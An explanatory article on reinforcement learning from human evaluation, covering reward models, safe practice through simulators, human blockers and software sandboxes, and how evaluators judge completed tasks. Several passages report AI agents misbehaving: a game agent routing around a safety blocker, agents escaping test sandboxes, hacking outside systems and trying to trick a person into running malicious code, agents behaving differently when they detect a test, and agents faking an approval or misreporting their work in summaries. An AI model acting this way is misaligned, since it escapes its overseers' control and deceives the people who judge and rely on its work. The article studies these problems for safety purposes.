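# Reinforcement learning from human evaluation of completed tasks: how it works, its delays and its indirect link to human goals

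## Training an agent on people's judgements of its work

In reinforcement learning from human evaluation, a computer program or robot attempts a task, people judge how it did, and a learning algorithm makes the behaviour they rated highly more likely in future attempts. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT. Researchers have applied it to video games, robots and language models.

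A program that files expense claims might take five steps in one attempt: it opens a photograph of a receipt, copies the amount and date into a form, picks a spending category, attaches the receipt and submits the claim. Someone in the accounts department then reads the claim and marks it acceptable or not.

The program is the *agent*. It observes a situation (here, whatever is on the screen) and chooses an action. Its rule for choosing is the *policy*, which usually gives each possible action a probability. At the category menu, for example, the agent might pick "travel" seven times in ten and "meals" the other three. Training changes these probabilities. The recorded sequence of situations and actions in an attempt is a *trajectory*, and a continuous part of it is a *segment*. The person in accounts is the *evaluator*, and their recorded judgement is a *verdict*.

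The learning algorithm itself works on numbers. A *reward* is a number for each step, and training tries to make the total large. That total is the *return*. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the first four steps earn nothing and submitting an acceptable claim earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. An agent that wandered through two needless menus on the way would get $0.9^6$, about 0.53, for the same claim, so discounting favours the shorter route. With $\gamma = 1$ the two attempts come out equal. Since a policy made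 of probabilities produces a different trajectory each time, training aims at the expected return, the average over all the attempts the policy might make.

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task such as an expense claim has no built-in score. The agent may need many thousands of attempts, and it is impractical for a person to score every step of each one. Developers therefore usually train a second model, the *reward model*, on evaluators' verdicts. It predicts the reward for a given behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has reviewed. The agent trains on these predictions, and evaluators judge some of its new attempts.

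### Why use people's judgements

For some tasks, it is hard to write the reward as code instead of learning it from people's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure how well an egg is scrambled.

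Designers can use an approximate reward, but approximate rewards go wrong in a fairly predictable way. A reward given only for success may be too rare to learn from, so the designer adds smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success. The agent can then collect these without succeeding. An expense agent rewarded for each field it fills in may learn to fill every field with invented figures. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that chased intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid losing points.

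Another alternative is to show the agent what to do, but that works only if somebody can do the task well. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) describes a robot arm with many joints working in a cramped space. A person may be unable to steer the arm past the obstacles, yet can easily see whether it reached its target. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people also do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. An agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator.

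So the case for evaluation rests on an assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that for many tasks people care about, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that this can fail when the whole output is a "yes" or a "no", because checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to write. The assumption is an intuition about many tasks, not a theorem about all of them, and how far it can be relied on depends on the task.

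If the assumption holds, the evaluator can say what counts as a good result and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it. The person in accounts never has to explain which of the five steps made the claim acceptable. Working that out is called *credit assignment*, and Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage of reward models that the learning algorithm does this instead of the user.

### Demonstration, intervention and evaluation

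Evaluation is one of several ways for a person to train a machine. In *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018) sort these methods into three groups by who is in control while the agent learns.

In learning from *demonstrations*, the person has full control and performs the task, and the agent learns to imitate them. For example, a clerk might file a few hundred claims while software records every click. The agent then starts with sensible behaviour and skips a long random search. This takes a lot of demonstrating (one self-driving project used around a hundred hours of human driving), and the agent's policy depends heavily on how varied and how good the recordings are.

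In learning from *interventions*, the agent works while a person watches and takes over when something is about to go badly wrong, such as the agent submitting a claim for $40,000 instead of $400. In one version, the person blocks the action and substitutes another, and the agent receives a negative reward. This prevents damage during training, but a person has to keep watching, which becomes a serious obstacle in complex environments where the agent needs millions of observations.

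When an agent learns from *evaluations*, it has control and the person only judges. According to Waytowich and colleagues, the main advantage is that the person needs to understand the goal but doesn't need to be able to perform the task. Goecks adds that this approach requires the least from the person. Adding evaluative feedback to demonstrations may also let the agent outperform the demonstrator, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021).

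Waytowich and colleagues list two drawbacks. If the agent acts faster than a person can react, it is hard to tell which action the feedback was about. People's standards also change as the agent's behaviour changes, which alters the reward that the algorithm is maximising. Early in training, an evaluator may approve any claim that has a receipt attached, but a month later reject the same claim because they now expect the right category too.

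Other authors point out that each judgement tells the agent little, a drawback that may matter more in practice. An agent told "rejected" does not learn that the right category was "meals". *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) makes this point about evaluative feedback generally, which judges what the agent did without showing what the best action would have been. The agent has to find the best action by trial and error, which is why Goecks warns of slow learning. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes the same trade-off for robots. Choosing the better of two attempts is often easier than guiding a robot through the task, but the robot may need many more rounds of feedback, which can be impractical for an ordinary user.

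Given these complementary weaknesses it is natural to combine the three, and Waytowich and colleagues propose doing so in a fixed order that they call the Cycle-of-Learning. They take the order from human teaching, where a teacher first shows, then steps in as needed, then offers criticism. It has four stages:

1. A person demonstrates the task. The agent learns a policy by imitation, and a separate algorithm infers from the demonstrations a first guess at the reward the person had in mind.
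2. The agent performs the task and the person takes over when necessary. Each takeover adds to the stock of demonstrations and produces a reward signal based on how much the person had to intervene. That signal trains a *critic*, a model that estimates the return an action will lead to.
3. The person stops taking over and only evaluates. The evaluations update the critic, the policy and the reward model.
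4. The agent practises alone, and the reward model supplies the rewards.

Evaluation works well after the first two stages because the agent by then produces at least some work worth judging. An agent that starts by clicking at random will almost never file a claim worth approving, and a long run of rejections contains hardly any information.

When to move from one stage to the next is less settled. Waytowich and colleagues suggest switching when the policy reaches a set level of performance, when one kind of human input runs out, or when the agent's actions have a higher estimated value than the person's. They offer these as ideas for further investigation and did not test the proposal in an experiment. Later work built parts of the proposal. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) joined the first two stages. Goecks reports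 that on a simulated drone-landing task, the combination beat either method alone at nearly every amount of human input, from 4 to 20 interactions. Goecks then linked imitation to reinforcement learning, again in simulation.

In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a robot model on much the same ingredients: demonstrations, the robot's own attempts with reward feedback, and corrections from experts who took over by remote control. The robot folds laundry in real homes and makes espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failure rate. This is decent evidence for combining the three kinds of input, but a result for the combination can't show how much evaluation contributed.

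### Feedback during the task and verdicts afterwards

"Evaluation" covers two different jobs. A *trainer* watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval immediately, while an evaluator reviews the record of a finished attempt, or of a segment, and gives a verdict minutes or weeks later. Waytowich and colleagues define learning from evaluations as real-time criticism, but they also include the ranking of recorded clips, which need not happen in real time.

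A live signal comes soon after the action it concerns, but the trainer has to be present and attentive, and training can go no faster than the trainer responds. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it usually impractical for a person to act directly as the reward function, because of the effort, because the agent would have to wait for each response, and because people find it hard to score every step consistently. When people judge recordings instead, the agent doesn't have to wait for them. The evaluator also sees how the attempt ended, which matters for an expense claim, where a third step that looked strange may turn out to have been right.

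An evaluator who judges a completed task has more context, but the algorithm gets less precise feedback. A single "rejected" covers all five steps when perhaps only one was wrong. Judgements of individual steps are easier to learn from but tedious to give. Judging segments is a compromise between judging each step and judging the whole task.

### Single replies and tasks with many steps

RLHF is best known for its use in chatbots, where the task is simpler. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard setup treats one prompt and one reply as a complete attempt. The prompt is the situation, the reply is the action, and the reply does not determine the next prompt. The reward applies to the whole reply, without discounting. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) formally describes this as a decision problem with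 a horizon of one step.

Tasks with many steps differ in kind from single-step tasks. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two term by term. In a task with many steps, the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and its actions can change them. It can run a search or alter a file as well as produce text. Reward may come at the end, at intermediate points, or both. An early mistake can spoil later steps that were reasonable in themselves. For example, if the agent chooses the wrong category at step three of a form, the form may require different information at step four. Human judgement is only one possible source of reward in such tasks. The paper's examples are automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

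When the reward comes from people, training has three main difficulties. The agent learns partly by failing, so it needs a place to practise where failed attempts do no serious harm. Feedback comes after the actions it concerns, and often before anyone can see their consequences, such as an auditor querying an approved claim eight months later. The agent also learns to produce what evaluators approve of, so it is aligned with their goals only indirectly, and only to the extent that their verdicts match those goals. Managing these difficulties takes human labour, because people must supervise practice, follow up on outcomes, and judge the work carefully enough for their approval to be a reliable sign of quality.

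### From interactive training to language-model agents

People were giving rewards to learning programs well before neural networks dominated the field. In *Cobot* (2000), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of a text-based online community reward and punish a software character, and 254 users did so over five months. Later in the decade, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* questioned whether algorithms interpret human rewards correctly, because people also used the reward signal to guide what a simulated robot would do next. TAMER, a 2009 method for learning from a trainer's live signals, became a standard reference for this line of work.

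A second line of research began in 2011, when two groups independently introduced learning from preferences, in which people say which behaviour is better without assigning a number. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied this to deep neural networks, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of short clips. Lambert dates the earliest work on language models to 2019, followed soon after by work on summarising, following instructions and answering questions with a web browser. The name RLHF only caught on in this period; Christiano and colleagues had called their subject preference-based reinforcement learning.

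Two things have changed since ChatGPT made RLHF famous. Much of the research effort has moved to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of a longer training process. Language models have also become agents that use tools over many steps, so judges must once again evaluate a whole trajectory, as they did for robots and games. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, tests how well automated judges can tell a good tool-using trajectory from a plausible bad one. All three types of judge performed much worse on long trajectories.

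## Where the agent can practise and fail safely

An evaluator's verdict comes after the attempt, so it cannot undo any harm the attempt caused. Suppose the expense agent submits a claim for $40,000 instead of $400 and the company pays it. The clerk can reject the claim the next morning, and training will make the mistake rarer, but the money has gone. Training also needs some mistakes, because evaluators can only mark down behaviour they have seen. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for *model-free* agents, which learn directly from rewards without building a model of how the world responds. Such an agent will not avoid a disastrous action unless it has already tried that action, or a similar one, and received a bad reward.

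An agent may need to make a dangerous mistake many times before it learns to avoid it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated arena with a cliff edge. Even in the best case, the agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. The penalty for each fall was one point. With penalties of five and ten points, training failed to settle on a working policy. The first fall might destroy a real robot, so either the failures have to happen somewhere harmless, or something other than the evaluation of the completed task has to stop the dangerous ones.

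### Simulators and the reality gap

The usual place for robots to practise safely is a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move. A crash there damages nothing, and a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit simulator practice with producing four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that have beaten human champions at racing.

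No simulator is exact. Researchers call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the *reality gap*. What it costs a particular policy $\pi$ is the *performance gap*:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

where $J$ is the expected return in each environment. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, without discounting, a policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones has a performance gap of 0.25.

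Some causes of the gap between simulation and reality are mundane. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less force than they would in the simulator, and parts wear with use. Contact is a bigger problem, because real materials deform, stick and slip in ways that simulators simplify to run quickly. People are even harder to simulate, and simulators usually represent them as figures with fixed patterns of movement. This is a serious limitation if, as Saunders and colleagues argue, safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

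Training reinforces whatever earns a high return, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. This makes the simulator's errors a more serious problem than random errors, which might be tolerable. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting such errors and then endanger the robot and anyone near it. An evaluator who watches only simulated clips is unlikely to notice, since the clips show the task succeeding. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator that counts an insertion as a success because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. The suggested remedy is to check simulated successes against physical outcomes, then redefine success and relabel the data. With human evaluators, that would mean replaying some approved attempts on hardware and correcting the verdicts that turn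 out wrong.

Success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three AI coding agents to write programs that make a robot arm push a T-shaped block onto a target. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot because friction and the block's movement varied from trial to trial. The experiment covered only one task and three agents, so it gives little evidence of how often success in simulation carries over.

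A simulator may not need to copy the real world exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can transfer successfully if it copes with the differences, and developers encourage this by randomly varying friction, mass and other properties during training. Developers can also build the simulator from the real scene. *RESET* (2026) does this from one real demonstration, improves the robot's program in simulation, and then runs the final program on physical robots. Three of its four robots had received no demonstration of their own. One of these, a Unitree G1, practised eight tasks in simulation and ran four on the real machine.

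### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Where no adequate simulator exists, human intervention can prevent harm as well as teach the agent. Saunders and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn this way without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as an action the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

Researchers trained agents on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic. In *Pong* the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders* the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner* it must not lose a life on the first level. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded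 each situation, the action the agent proposed, and whether the researcher blocked it.

The researchers then used these records to train a *blocker*, a neural network that predicts whether the person would have stepped in. They set it to block in uncertain cases, since a needless block does much less harm than a missed catastrophe. The blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

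Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the blocker oversaw them, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Goecks later summarised this work as training agents "without a single catastrophe", which is true only of *Pong* and *Space Invaders*.

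In *Road Runner*, the agent had an incentive to die. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the blocker let it through. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20. The fix took little time, but they needed the deaths to discover the problem, and in a real task those deaths would have been accidents.

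The blocker has to stay on for as long as the agent keeps learning, even if catastrophic actions carry a heavy penalty. The study also tested agents that received large penalties but that nobody blocked after the first phase, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it stops seeing examples of it, and further training can erase the lesson. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action at a dangerous moment varied between about one in a billion and 0.3.

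The main obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of watching, $C$, as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples. For *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little under four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that careful, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a harder game where the agent can walk off ledges in many different rooms, they estimated at least a year.

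These figures describe the agents and small neural networks of 2017, and a modern blocker would probably need fewer examples. But the formula implies that, whatever the technology, the safer the agent already is, the longer a person has to watch to see it do something dangerous. The paper suggests having the agent seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. The second idea saves time only if the rule for calling never misses a new danger.

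Blocking also requires that a person can see the danger coming and react in time. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that one action could avert at the last moment. A person can likewise prevent a $40,000 claim from being submitted by stopping the final click. Many disasters can't be averted that late, and in some the decisive error comes hundreds of steps earlier.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

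People can also judge an attempt that the agent hasn't made. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST, which has three steps:

1. Developers train a predictive model on recorded behaviour. Given a situation and an action, it predicts what happens next.
2. The method uses this model to compose imagined trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with it.
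3. The agent starts to act in the real environment, using both models to plan.

The method doesn't compose its trajectories at random. Some are cases where the reward model is uncertain. Others are cases that it rates very highly, which lets the person catch behaviour that only looks good to the model, or very poorly, which supplies examples of danger. A last group simply differs from anything the person has labelled so far. For each purpose the method looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

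$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be and $p$ is the probability that the predictive model gives to the trajectory. A small $\lambda$ allows strange but informative scenes, and a large one keeps them plausible. In a car-racing game, the method did best when it showed only trajectories that the predictive model considered possible.

In a simple navigation task with a trap, the ReQueST agent never entered the trap, while agents that had learned from real attempts failed 75% of the time. The comparison favoured ReQueST because the researchers started training far from the trap, so an agent limited to real attempts would hardly ever see it. A program also stood in for the human evaluator. The predictive model learned from random exploration, which can itself enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues reply that the same exploration could serve many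 later tasks, and that recordings of careful experts could replace it.

Rahtz and colleagues tested the method with real people in the arena with the cliff edge, where the agent had to collect three apples. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay out of danger, which gave 160 hours of recordings for the predictive model. Judging the imagined clips took only ten more hours. Depending on the size of the arena, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before.

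The agent was safer but ate only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three. It also didn't learn the task from human judgement alone, because the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. Without the bonus, the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The contractor who judged the clips drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. When the feedback was instead a simple label of good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten, which left few successes to reward.

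In a second arena, the further apart two movable blocks were, the higher the agent's reward. The ordinary agent mostly pushed the blocks apart and ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because it took its rewards from a model of human judgements and had learned from that model to avoid the blocks.

It is less clear whether this works outside a simulated arena. Rahtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much data their method would need for a job such as loading a dishwasher. Few people can safely explore some tasks, such as flying a helicopter. Some tasks have no near misses to learn from. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Evaluators must also recognise danger, which Rahtz and colleagues expect to become harder as AI systems find subtler ways to interfere with their own rewards.

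### Supervised practice on real robots

A robot that practises on real hardware avoids the gap between simulation and reality. But its failures must not destroy the robot or its surroundings, and someone or something has to reset the scene after every attempt.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built HIL-SERL, an influential system for this kind of training. An operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot through examples of success and failure, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The classifier then supplies the reward, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so the human judges success mainly at the start. The operator also provides 20 to 30 demonstrations. Then the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

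Much of the safety comes from ordinary engineering. In tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limits the robot's movements so even random actions do no damage. A script or the operator resets the scene. The researchers also chose goals that are easy to undo. When the robot inserts a memory card into a computer, it succeeds by pushing the card fully in without closing the latch, so the card comes out again for the next attempt.

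The results were strong for 2024. The robots succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of practice, although fitting a timing belt took six hours. Human corrections were important for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robots succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card and none with a car dashboard. Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower was too fast for a person to correct, so the robot learned it from demonstrations and its own practice.

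The weakness of HIL-SERL is that it takes too much of the operator's time. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that a person controlled the robot for 54% of the training steps across five tasks. Their successor system uses software for most of this work. One component steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and another runs a short program of basic movements, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again. A scheduler learns when to use each one and when to let the robot act on its own. Human control fell to 0.77% of steps, and the robots succeeded in 269 of 300 test attempts, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL.

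The robots still received help on 56% of steps, but nearly all of it now came from software. The 0.77% counts only the steps that a person controlled, not the time that somebody spent ready to take over. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety backstop and report that people used it mainly early in training, when the policy was most likely to enter unsafe states.

Other groups are automating the resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier robots that learn to undo their own work, or practise pairs of tasks in which one ends where the other starts. In one project, a second robot acts as teacher and resets the scene. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents write the reset routine and the test for success, and people assess both before training. An attempt ends if the robot moves outside fixed limits. Once training starts, people no longer judge individual attempts, so an error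 in the success test would affect every attempt that follows.

### Sandboxes for software agents

An expense agent can pay the wrong person, delete a record or email a customer by mistake. Developers therefore let language-model agents practise in a *sandbox*, a copy of the software cut off from the real accounts and data. A sandbox for the expense agent would need invented employees, receipts and spending rules, and a payment step that transfers no money. It would also need to respond to mistakes as the real software does, or the agent would learn to recover from errors that never occur in real use. For example, if the agent picks the wrong category, the form would have to show the same follow-up questions as the real one.

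Different kinds of work need different sandboxes. Epoch AI, a research group, describes two common types. A sandbox for programming holds a snapshot of a code repository, with an operating system, tools and a grader that runs the tests. A sandbox for booking a holiday home is an imitation website with realistic listings, prices and filters. Office work needs several applications that share files. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a virtual desktop computer for work that moves between applications, and a resettable Android system with 20 apps.

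Real websites are poor places for an agent to practise, even apart from the danger. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes how they ask for logins, limit the number of requests, and change in ways that nobody can reproduce or reverse. The paper instead uses purpose-built imitation applications, whose contents a program can set, inspect and restore. The program can also list exactly what the agent changed, which makes the agent's work easier to judge.

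Resetting matters as much for software as for robots. If yesterday's attempt left a claim in the system, today's correct claim may look like a duplicate, and the agent will get a bad verdict for good work. *WebArena* (2023), an early set of practice websites, packed each site and its data into a container, a self-contained bundle of software. To reset a site, the user deletes the container and starts a fresh one from the original. Newer systems can also return to a point partway through a task. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) saves snapshots of a code repository so that an agent can try different continuations from the same point.

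When training needs many thousands of attempts, restarting the whole system for each one is slow. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) keeps the applications running and swaps only the data that belongs to each attempt. This made practice up to 6.2 times faster and cut the memory each copy uses by a factor of up to 9.2.

Sandboxes can also malfunction, as when a page doesn't load or a button in the copy does nothing. An evaluator who sees only that the claim never went through may blame the agent, and training will then discourage behaviour that was fine. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, reviewers go through the complete trajectory to separate the agent's failures from the environment's, and report the environment's failures for repair.

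Specialist companies now build imitation websites for agents to practise on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that one often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, two hundred would cost $4 million, a small sum for a leading laboratory but more than most university groups can afford.

Automation may reduce the cost. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 244 websites from their real addresses without manual work on individual sites, which at $20,000 each would have cost nearly $5 million. The paper also describes problems with the alternatives: copies that people help to build need engineering for every site, copies that a model generates can drift away from the original, and recordings of real pages respond only to actions that somebody captured. Such recordings are a poor fit for an agent that is supposed to make mistakes. Training a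 small model on attempts from the rebuilt sites raised its success rate on a separate test, WebArena-Verified, by 13 percentage points, so some of what it learned on the copies carried over.

### Escapes and suspected tests

An agent that plays *Pong* cannot act outside the game, but a language-model agent can sometimes get out of its sandbox, because it works with files, networks and passwords, and the sandbox is built from the same things. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

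The European Union's AI Office considered the companies' disclosures insufficient and asked for more information, Euronews reported. Formal investigations could begin as early as December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act applies, and that some argue its research exemption covers such testing.

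OpenAI's incident happened during cybersecurity evaluations in July, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which recounts reporting by Bloomberg. The incidents show that developers can't assume a sandbox will contain agents this capable, and training sandboxes rely on the same kind of barriers. But the incidents don't give a failure rate for ordinary training, because an agent in a hacking test has an obvious reason to look for weaknesses, unlike one practising expense claims.

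An agent can also escape a sandbox by tricking the people around it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Anyone who supervises or judges an agent's work during training could be targeted in the same way.

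Even a sandbox that contains an agent securely can mislead evaluators, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently outside it. This is a new version of the reality gap. A robot's policy can fail to transfer because the simulator modelled friction incorrectly, and more data from the real robot will reveal the error. A language-model agent might work carefully because it has detected the sandbox, and evaluators would then approve behaviour that it doesn't show elsewhere.

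More realistic sandboxes would make tests harder for the agent to recognise, but they can also make the agent harder to contain. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, runs its own copies of the websites that hold task information and gives each agent a separate set of data. It also gives the agent full access to the open web for searching, because real office work needs it. Every such connection makes the practice more like the job, but also gives the agent another route to systems it was not meant to touch.

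## What evaluators see and how they record a judgement

Once an attempt has ended, an evaluator has to judge it from some record, and the choice of record can change the verdict. Suppose the expense agent has to claim $84 for a client dinner, and company rules require a manager's approval for any meal over $50. The agent fills in the form correctly, but the form won't submit because the approval box is empty. The agent ticks the box, although no manager has approved anything, and submits the claim. The evaluator might see any of four records:

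- The final screen shows a submitted claim with the right amount, date, category and receipt. The evaluator accepts it.
- A video clip of the screen shows the agent ticking the box. An evaluator who knows the rule may pause there, but nothing in the clip shows whether a manager approved the meal. A hurried evaluator would probably accept the claim.
- The full action log contains the refused submission, the ticked box and no message to any manager. An evaluator who reads that far rejects the claim.
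- The agent's own summary reads "Submitted the $84 dinner claim with manager approval". The evaluator accepts it and now believes something false.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a real summary of the last kind, from a test with simulated airline customers. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a "regular" member, and then passed her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The test's automatic check gave full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. A colleague who read only the note might well have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

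The full log is the safest of the four records, but it is slow to read and still incomplete. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 107 sessions between users and an agent. At least one of its measures flagged a problem in 55 sessions, but the measure that looked at the agent's execution flagged only 6. Some flags may be wrong, so the true gap may be smaller. The user's next message can also help identify failures, since users repeated their request after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones.

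Evaluators can also inspect the software itself. For the dinner claim, they would open the list of approvals. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a system by Cui and colleagues in which an automated judge inspects the computer without changing anything. The inspection raised accuracy on a standard set of computer tasks from 84.7% to 92.9%.

### Forms of verdict

After looking at the record, the evaluator has to express an opinion in a form an algorithm can use. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten kinds of feedback, from a yes-or-no critique to ordinary language. One way to compare them is by how many bits of information a single verdict can carry. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely.

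The simplest form is a *success label*. The evaluator checks how the attempt ended and marks it as a success or a failure, which can take seconds if the result is visible. The label carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the average label carries only 0.29 bits, because the evaluator nearly always gives the same answer. Most of the difficulty comes from borderline cases, such as a claim with the right amount in the wrong category. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared experts' labels for web tasks with labels from fixed rules and from a language-model judge. The rules produced fewer success labels than the experts did, and the judge nearly always produced more. On two sets of tasks, the rules' labels and the experts' labels put two models in opposite orders.

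A *numerical score* can carry more information, up to about 3.3 bits on the scale from 1 to 10 that *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses. The evaluator watches only one attempt, but has to decide between close scores such as 6 and 7, and may decide differently at another time. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to attempts that had earned similar returns. Even so, agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on consistent, simulated ones.

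A *choice between two attempts* needs no scale. The evaluator watches two clips and picks the better one, usually with the option to answer "same" or "can't tell". A plain choice carries at most one bit and requires watching two clips, so it is inefficient in theory. Its popularity depends on the assumption that people find comparing easier than scoring. An evaluator can also record how strong the preference is. Makarov tested this variant in *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), but with simulated feedback, so the results can't show whether people find it easy.

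People who compare clips may also respond to qualities that the task's official score leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between clips of a robot, with each clip's score shown as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Whether that is an error depends on whether the people who want the robot care how it moves.

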